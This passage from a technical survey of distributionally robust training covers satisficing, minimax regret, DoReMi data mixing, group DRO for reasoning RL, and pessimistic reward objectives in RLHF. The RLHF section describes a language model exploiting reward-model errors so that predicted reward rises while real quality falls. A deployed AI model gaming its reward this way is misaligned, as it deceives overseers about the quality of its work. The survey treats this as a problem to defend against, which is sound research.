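| 0.099 (10% above the minimum) | 3.21 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.77 |
| 0.135 (50% above) | 0.59 | 0.222 | 0.105 | 0.61 |
| 0.180 (100% above) | 0.21 | 0.339 | 0.147 | 0.44 |

The average loss rises much less than the target allows. With a target 50% above the minimum, it rises by 16%, because the target limits the tilted loss, which gives extra weight to the minority's higher losses. At a target of 0.25, the fragility reaches zero and the prediction is 0.5, the same as under group DRO.

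The tilted loss gives a bound of this form for any model and any positive $\lambda$, including a model trained with a KL ball, so DRO models also have the protection beyond any fixed ball that Yan and colleagues present as an advantage over DRO. In the example, a KL ball of radius 0.063 gives the same prediction as the target of 0.135. The practical difference is that the user chooses the model by its loss on the training data. Like a KL ball, the method offers no protection against distributions that contain new examples.

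One of their experiments used the HIV data that Duchi and Namkoong also studied, and varied the mix of the two classes in the test set. The model trained with a target 10% above the minimum loss did better than ERM on every measure and at every size of shift. With a target 50% above the minimum, performance hardly fell as the shift grew, but it was worse on data like the training set.

Another experiment used versions of CIFAR-10 in which the rarest class had a tenth or a hundredth as many training images as the most common class. The test set had equal numbers of images from each class. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

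| Method | Average, ratio 1:10 | Worst class, ratio 1:10 | Average, ratio 1:100 | Worst class, ratio 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 65.8 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| CVaR | 75.3 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 10.5 |
| KL satisficing | 76.3 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 50.3 |

The improvement is large when the classes are very unequal, but it was measured under a shift, and the study doesn't report accuracy on the training mixture, which ERM fits best. The comparison with CVaR also favours satisficing, because this version of satisficing allowed only the class proportions to change, while CVaR could reweight every image separately. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, satisficing raised average accuracy from 24.8% to 27.8% at the 1:100 ratio, but every method scored zero on the worst class.

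The tilted loss may help little with other kinds of shift. When Hanselle and colleagues tuned its strength directly, its error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 26.0%, compared with 25.1% for ERM and 19.5% for Wasserstein DRO. They chose these settings on clean images. Choosing them on images with the same kind of corruption as the test set lowered the tilted loss's error only to 24.4%. This is unsurprising because reweighting clean images cannot reproduce blur or noise.

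### Subtracting unavoidable loss

Worst-case loss does not distinguish between a group that is hard to predict and a group that the model predicts badly. Suppose the majority's outcome is always 0, while the minority, 10% of the population, has outcomes with mean 1 and variance 1. The model again predicts one constant $c$ under squared loss. The majority's loss is $c^2$ and the minority's is $(1-c)^2+1$, where the final 1 is the variance of the minority's outcomes and cannot be removed by any choice of $c$.

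In group DRO, the adversary puts all the weight on the minority until $c$ reaches 1, because the minority's loss is larger for every smaller $c$. At $c=1$, the model predicts the minority's mean exactly and both losses are 1, but the majority's loss has risen from almost nothing.

Regret avoids this by comparing each loss with the lowest loss that a model of the same class could achieve under the same distribution:

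$$\text{Regret}_Q(\theta) = \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] - \min_{\theta'}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta';x,y)].$$

Minimax regret training selects the model with the smallest worst-case regret over the uncertainty set. In the example, subtracting the lowest achievable loss removes the minority's noise and leaves regrets of $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, which are equal at $c=0.5$.

| Training | Prediction | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Worst-case regret |
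|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case loss | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the noise, both robust objectives would give a prediction of 0.5, and adding noise to the minority changes only the DRO prediction. Minimising regret is a special case of Słowik and Bottou's calibrated DRO, which subtracts a constant from each group's loss. For regret, that constant is the lowest loss achievable for the group.

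*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example with two candidate predictions, 0.3 and 0.6. In one population the outcome is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst-case loss is slightly lower (0.26 against 0.29). However, the worst-case regret is 0.21 for the prediction of 0.6 and 0.03 for the prediction of 0.3.

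They also give a case where regret arguably selects the wrong model. The figures below set a small constant in their example to 0.01.

| Model | Loss in population 1 | Loss in population 2 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B and DRO selects C. B's loss is 0.01 lower than C's in population 1 but 0.50 higher in population 2. The problem arises because model A has zero loss in population 1, so B and C both have large regret there compared with A. Agarwal and Zhang note that such differences in loss may result from overfitting.

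A flexible network makes this problem severe. If it can fit every training example, the lowest training loss is zero for every group, so the measured regret equals the loss and minimax regret reduces to DRO. Subtracting each group's unavoidable loss helps only if the estimate of that loss is realistic, which is difficult for a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land.

Limiting regret also may not be the user's goal. A patient harmed by a wrong prediction is no better off because any other model would have done as badly. In this example, someone who cares about the size of the minority's errors might accept DRO's prediction of 1, which lowers the minority's loss from 1.25 to 1.00 but raises everyone else's by 0.75.

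If losses are bounded and no example can count more than $B$ times its usual share, the worst-case regret of a model trained with this method exceeds the lowest possible value by a term of order $B/\sqrt N$. For squared loss and a convex model class, Agarwal and Zhang bound the worst-case regret by a constant multiple of its lowest possible value plus a term of order $B/N$. They prove that DRO's worst-case risk cannot always converge that fast, because raw losses vary more between samples than differences in loss do. A scaled version of their method divides each regret by a measure of how hard that regret is to estimate. When one model is best for every distribution, this gives tighter guarantees for distributions close to the training data.

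Computation is the main obstacle. The algorithm first trains a separate model for each distribution in the set to find the lowest loss achievable on that distribution. It then repeatedly trains on a weighted mixture and shifts weight towards the distributions with the highest regret. The analysis covers a finite list of distributions and suggests $N^2$ rounds for $N$ examples, or a million rounds for 1,000 examples, although far fewer may be enough in practice. Agarwal and Zhang support the method with proofs rather than benchmark results, and leave algorithms for large datasets to future work. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) addresses the computation needed for the same objective.

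### Protecting against most perturbations

Adversarial training protects an image classifier against small changes to each input. It is closely related to Wasserstein DRO, but it limits how far each input may move rather than the average distance. For every training image, it finds the permitted change that raises the loss most and trains on the altered image. A single harmful change can therefore determine the loss on an image, even if that change would almost never occur by chance.

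Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, allow the classifier to fail on a small share $\nu$ of the possible changes. Let $\delta$ be a random change to the input $x$, and $h$ the classifier. For the error rate, the objective is

$$\min_h\; \mathbb P_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb P_\delta\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big] > \nu\,\Big].$$

With $\nu=0.01$, an image counts as an error only if more than 1% of the random changes cause a mistake. For other losses, the corresponding objective is a high quantile of the loss over the changes, averaged over the images. Quantiles are hard to optimise, so the algorithm minimises CVaR over the changes instead. It draws random changes for each image, estimates a loss threshold for that image, and updates the network using the changes whose losses exceed the threshold.

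The experiments on CIFAR-10 allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. PGD and DALE are forms of adversarial training.

| Method | Unaltered images | Random changes | Correct on at least 99% of changes | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| PGD | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| DALE | 84.8 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 50.0 |
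| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The new method lost only 0.6 points of average accuracy relative to ERM, compared with about ten points for the two forms of adversarial training. It was also the most accurate under random changes. Its lead in the fourth column is 5.7 points, slightly less than the six the paper claims. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was more accurate than ERM even on unaltered images (95.0% against 94.4%).

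But on CIFAR-10, a deliberate attacker could fool it on more than 99% of the test images. On SVHN, its accuracy under attack was 3.1%, compared with 54.9% for the best form of adversarial training. Lowering $\nu$ improved accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

The theory helps explain both results. For two Gaussian classes and changes drawn uniformly from a ball, Robey and colleagues prove that, for any positive $\nu$, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The gap does not disappear if the classifier must withstand every change.

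The trade-off nearly vanishes because the requirement is much weaker. A random change in a high-dimensional space hardly moves the input in any particular direction. For Gaussian data with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the classifier that tolerates failure on 1% of random changes is the same as the one that resists every change within a ball about 4% as wide as the original.

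The distribution of changes matters as much as the tolerance. Making a photograph slightly brighter raises all its pixel values together, which independent random changes would practically never do, so the classifier can fail on the brighter photograph without affecting the training objective. A user who expects photographs from a new camera would need to include realistic brightness changes in training. Robey and colleagues suggest extending the method to more general shifts.

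### What the user must know, and what improves

Each objective replaces the radius, or supplements it, with something else that the user has to supply.

| Objective | What the user chooses | What the choice requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed loss | An uncertainty set and a weight | A view of how much the worst case matters |
| Robust satisficing | A loss target and a distance | A limit on acceptable training loss |
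| Worst-case regret | A set of distributions | A good estimate of the lowest loss under each |
| Probabilistic robustness | A distribution of changes and a tolerance | Knowledge of how inputs will vary in use |

The loss target is probably the easiest to set, since it only requires calculating ERM's training loss and deciding how far above it to go. Because the target is set without knowledge of the coming shift, it cannot ensure enough protection against it. Regret requires more information and is most useful when groups differ greatly in how predictable they are.

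In the constant-prediction examples, none of these objectives improves the trade-off. Mixing, satisficing and regret all select predictions between the two group means, where any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. They can still avoid a very poor compromise, as regret does by reducing the average loss from 1.00 under DRO to 0.35.

A new objective can improve both average accuracy and robustness when the old one protects against the wrong thing. For random noise in photographs, probabilistically robust training is a better choice than PGD training because it is more accurate on both unaltered and randomly changed images, but it is not a better choice against an attacker. A new objective can also improve both measures when data are limited, if it regularises the model more effectively.

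Methods should be compared at equal average accuracy, so that a milder setting isn't mistaken for a real improvement. For example, satisficing with a target of 0.135 looks much less conservative than a KL ball of radius 0.5, which moves the constant prediction almost to 0.5, but it would look no different from a KL ball of radius 0.063.

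## What does worst-case training cost in language models?

The cost depends on what the adversary is allowed to change. In a 2019 experiment, a method that guards against changes in topic did slightly worse than ERM when no shift occurred. In 2026 experiments, a form of group DRO raised average accuracy on reasoning problems, while training for the worst-case reward did clearly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

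Language models are trained in stages, and the uncertainty set contains something different at each. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, the set usually contains different mixtures of topics or sources. In reinforcement learning, where the model receives rewards for good responses, the set may contain different mixtures of prompts, such as easy and hard problems. If the rewards come from a second model that learned them from people's preferences, the set may instead contain other plausible rewards. It could also contain different mixtures of users who disagree about what a good response is.

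### From the worst sentences to the worst topics

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues trained models on Yelp reviews mixed with news. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained by ERM on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When news made up 90% of the training text, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

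Ordinary CVaR made this much worse. With $\alpha = 0.2$, which trains on the worst fifth of sentences, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture. The worst fifth can consist entirely of garbled sentences that no one would want to model. Because a language model's probabilities add up to 1, any probability it gives to garbled sentences leaves less for valid ones.

Topic CVaR restricts the adversary to changing the proportions of topics. An algorithm sorts the sentences into ten topics by their vocabulary. During training, the topics with the highest losses receive up to $1/\alpha$ times their usual weight. The method measures each topic's loss relative to that of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Without this baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews.

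When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ERM. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data. When the training text contained only reviews, so there was no shift, the most cautious setting ($\alpha = 0.2$) raised perplexity by about 2 points, or 6%, compared with ERM. Oren and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for the mixture with 90% news, though their plot of individual sentences shows ERM doing better on common news sentences.

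A simple calculation suggests that this loss could be small. Suppose that a model has learned both topics perfectly and only needs a probability for each at the start of a sentence. ERM gives news a probability of 0.9, and topic CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ gives it 0.5. The average loss rises by 0.37 per sentence. For 20-word sentences, this raises perplexity on the training mixture by about 2%, while perplexity on reviews falls by about 8%. The topic is usually clear after the first few words, so later predictions need no compromise. The trade-off would be larger for a model too small to learn both topics well.

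### Using group DRO to choose the training text

Later work on pretraining used a robust model to choose the data for an ordinary one. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied this idea to the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, or domains, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using each domain's loss in excess of the reference model's, and record the average weight each domain receives.
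3. Train a large model in the ordinary way on text drawn in those proportions.

The table gives log-perplexity, the average loss itself, so lower is better. The averages weight all 22 domains equally.

| Model | Worst domain | Average | Domains better than ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters, ERM on the default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | |
| 280 million, group DRO | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 |
| 280 million, ERM on the new mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 |
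| 1 billion, ERM on the default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| 1 billion, group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 1 billion, ERM on the new mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 |
| 8 billion, ERM on the default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | |
| 8 billion, ERM on the mixture found at 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 |

The billion-parameter robust model was worse than ERM in every domain, so it would be worse on any mixture of them. Its average perplexity was about 16% higher. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is the training procedure, which multiplies the losses by the domain weights instead of drawing more text from the domains with high weights.

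The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture was better in every domain, including those whose share had fallen. Its average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks was 6.5 points higher. Such gains are possible because a model can learn more from a different mixture in a limited number of training steps. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, which leaves room for text that also helps with other domains. The new mixture raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61%.

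Other researchers have had less success with DoReMi. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that DoReMi's published weights gave an average perplexity 0.7% worse than the default mixture. *Aioli* (2024) compares DoReMi with stratified sampling, a simple baseline, on six combinations of text. DoReMi lowered perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three and raised it by 0.7 to 6.9 points on the others. In *SampleMix* (2025), DoReMi's gains were small. Average accuracy was 46.4%, against 46.1% with the ordinary mixture, and perplexity on the Pile was 26.5, against 26.9. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger gain over uniform sampling (3.30 against 4.13) but describes DoReMi's gains as unstable.

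DoReMi's result depends on the text and on the mixture used for comparison. Even where DoReMi works, it doesn't show that robust models have become less conservative, because the final model is trained in the ordinary way on different data.

### Reasoning problems grouped by difficulty

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied group DRO to mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. Their baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the average for that problem.

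Their method groups problems by how well the model is currently doing on them. It records how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds and sorts the problems into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A problem moves to another bin as the model improves. Two separate methods use these bins:

- Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average of the training loss in each bin and gives exponentially more weight to bins with higher averages, up to a cap. Averaging within bins keeps a common bin from gaining weight merely because it contains many problems.
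- Rollout-GDRO changes the number of attempts per problem, between 2 and 12, while keeping the overall average at 4.

The second method is easiest to understand as a way to reduce noise. Panaganti and colleagues show that the best number of attempts for a bin is proportional to the square root of its variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, they should get 2 and 6 attempts. This reduces the noise in the average update by 20% compared with 4 attempts each, using the same amount of compute.

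They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,100 problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three columns are averages of the six mathematics and science benchmark scores they report, and the last three give the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

| Model size | Average, GRPO | Average, Prompt-GDRO | Average, Rollout-GDRO | Best of 8, GRPO | Best of 8, Prompt-GDRO | Best of 8, Rollout-GDRO |
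|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.8 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 38.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 43.6 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Average accuracy did not fall. Both methods beat GRPO on every benchmark at every model size, although some differences were tiny and the scores come from each run's best checkpoint. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group of problems was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that uses fixed categories, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues don't report average accuracy for this test, so it doesn't show the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy.

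These gains may have little to do with protecting the worst case. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal their average and GRPO gets no training signal from it. Ordinary training wastes computation on problems the model already solves, and a strict worst-case method could waste it on problems the model never solves. Prompt-GDRO's weights instead moved towards bins 6 to 8, where at least one of eight attempts succeeded 60% to 90% of the time. The method seems mainly to give more weight to problems the model can still learn from, which would explain why average accuracy rises.

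### Pessimism about a learned reward

For most requests, no program can check whether a response is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a reward model to predict preferences from people's comparisons of pairs of responses, and trains the language model to obtain high predicted rewards. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to exploit them, so that the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. Training directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not remove this problem.

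One defence is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe the reward $r$ of a response by a probability distribution $p$. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ but pays a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The robust reward is then

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb E_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

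This is the tilted loss from robust satisficing with the sign reversed. The robust reward can never exceed the mean, because the adversary can leave $p$ unchanged without penalty.

Suppose a response has an 80% chance of a reward of 1 and a 20% chance of −1, so its mean reward is 0.6. At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the chance of the −1 reward from 20% to 65%, and the robust reward is 0.18. The last column shows a common approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is exact when the reward has a normal distribution.

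| $\beta$ | Robust reward | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

As $\beta$ grows, the robust reward approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ falls to zero, it approaches the worst possible reward, −1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation is far below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that several existing ways of combining scores from multiple reward models are special cases of the formula: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

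Suppose the only alternative is a response with a certain reward of 0.3. RLHF usually adds a second KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its original version. If that penalty also has a weight of 1 and the original model gives the two responses equally often, training on the mean reward raises the uncertain response's share to 57%, while training on the robust reward lowers it to 47%. If the original distribution is correct, the expected reward is 0.47 after training on the mean reward and 0.44 after training on the robust reward.

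The two penalties have different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues give them the same weight only for simplicity. With a shared weight, letting the language model move further from its original version also makes the reward more pessimistic. The paper contains no experiments. The formula is useful only if the estimated uncertainty is realistic.

### From worst-case reward to worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret is how far the model's expected reward falls short of the best achievable under the same plausible reward. For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the model gives it. The adversary may change the rewards by up to $\delta$ in total.

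Against worst-case reward, the adversary spends its whole budget on lowering the reward of the model's most common response, so training maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i .$$

The only way to reduce the penalty is to spread probability more evenly. When the measure is regret, the adversary does most damage by raising the reward of a response that the model gives too rarely. The worst-case regret is

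$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i .$$

The first maximum depends on $\hat r_i$ as well as $\pi_i$, so the model hedges mostly by giving probability to responses with high learned rewards. The table shows the solutions for a budget of 2 and three responses with learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Objective | Reward 1 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0 | Expected learned reward |
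|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Worst-case reward | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |

Regret also causes the loss of confidence seen in robust classifiers. As the budget grows without limit, the probabilities of all responses still become equal, but more slowly.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, minimising worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case reward. This supports the claim that minimising regret is less conservative than DRO. It doesn't show an advantage over ordinary training, because with a correct ranking the best policy is always to give the top response.

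Nobody can list all the responses a language model might give, so the practical algorithm works with samples and changes only the rewards used by GRPO:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each response receives a bonus proportional to $e^{(\hat r_i - \delta \tilde\pi_i)/\tau}$, where $\tilde\pi_i$ is its share of the 16 responses' total probability. The bonus is largest for responses with a high score and a low probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the bonus is spread.
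3. GRPO compares the adjusted rewards within the group and updates the model.

The budget $\delta$ grows with the KL divergence between the current model and the original one, because the reward model is likely to be less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

### How much of the gain comes from less conservatism?

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, for 300 updates. A separate, larger reward model provided the "gold" measure of quality. On 5,000 pairs of responses, it agreed with the reward model used in training 85.7% of the time. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five runs, and the training reward at the same point. Both are given as improvements over the original model. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method related to GRPO.

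| Method | Highest gold reward | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Five reward models, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Five reward models, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The full regret method improved on GRPO by 0.16, or 13%, but the evidence about conservatism comes from comparing the two robust objectives. Worst-case reward lost 0.48 relative to GRPO. Replacing it with worst-case regret recovered most of that loss even in the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one response and apparently uses a fixed budget. This version still did slightly worse than both PPO and GRPO. Regret beat ordinary training only when the bonus was spread across responses and the budget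 grew. The table has no equivalent version of worst-case reward, which a growing budget might also have helped.

Pessimism didn't always lower the gold reward. With five reward models, subtracting the variance raised it from 0.94 to 1.00. Both scores were below GRPO's, but the five reward models were different and smaller, so that gap is little evidence about pessimism. The variance penalty may have had a different effect from the worst-case reward because it falls on responses the reward models disagree about, whereas the worst-case reward penalises any response that the model gives often.

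Wang and colleagues used the gold model to tune the settings and to find each method's highest point. Someone training a real system would have less information for deciding when to stop, so they might not match the results in the table.

They also varied the quality of the reward model, which gives some idea of how much robustness hurts when there is little error to protect against. With a reward model that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time, all the methods had similar results, so robustness neither helped nor hurt much. With one that agreed only 73.6% of the time, the methods differed more and over-optimisation was more severe. The regret method had its clearest advantage in the main experiment, where the reward model's quality was between these two.

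### When users disagree

The regret method protects against errors in the average reward, but it can still neglect a minority of users. Wang and colleagues allow for a distribution of rewards across users, but their objective depends only on its mean. Suppose 90% of users rate one response at 1 and the other 10% rate it at −1, while everyone rates a second response at 0.7. The first has the higher mean, 0.8, so with accurate rewards it has no regret. Group DRO over the two groups would choose the second, which would lower the average rating by 0.1 and raise the minority's from −1 to 0.7.
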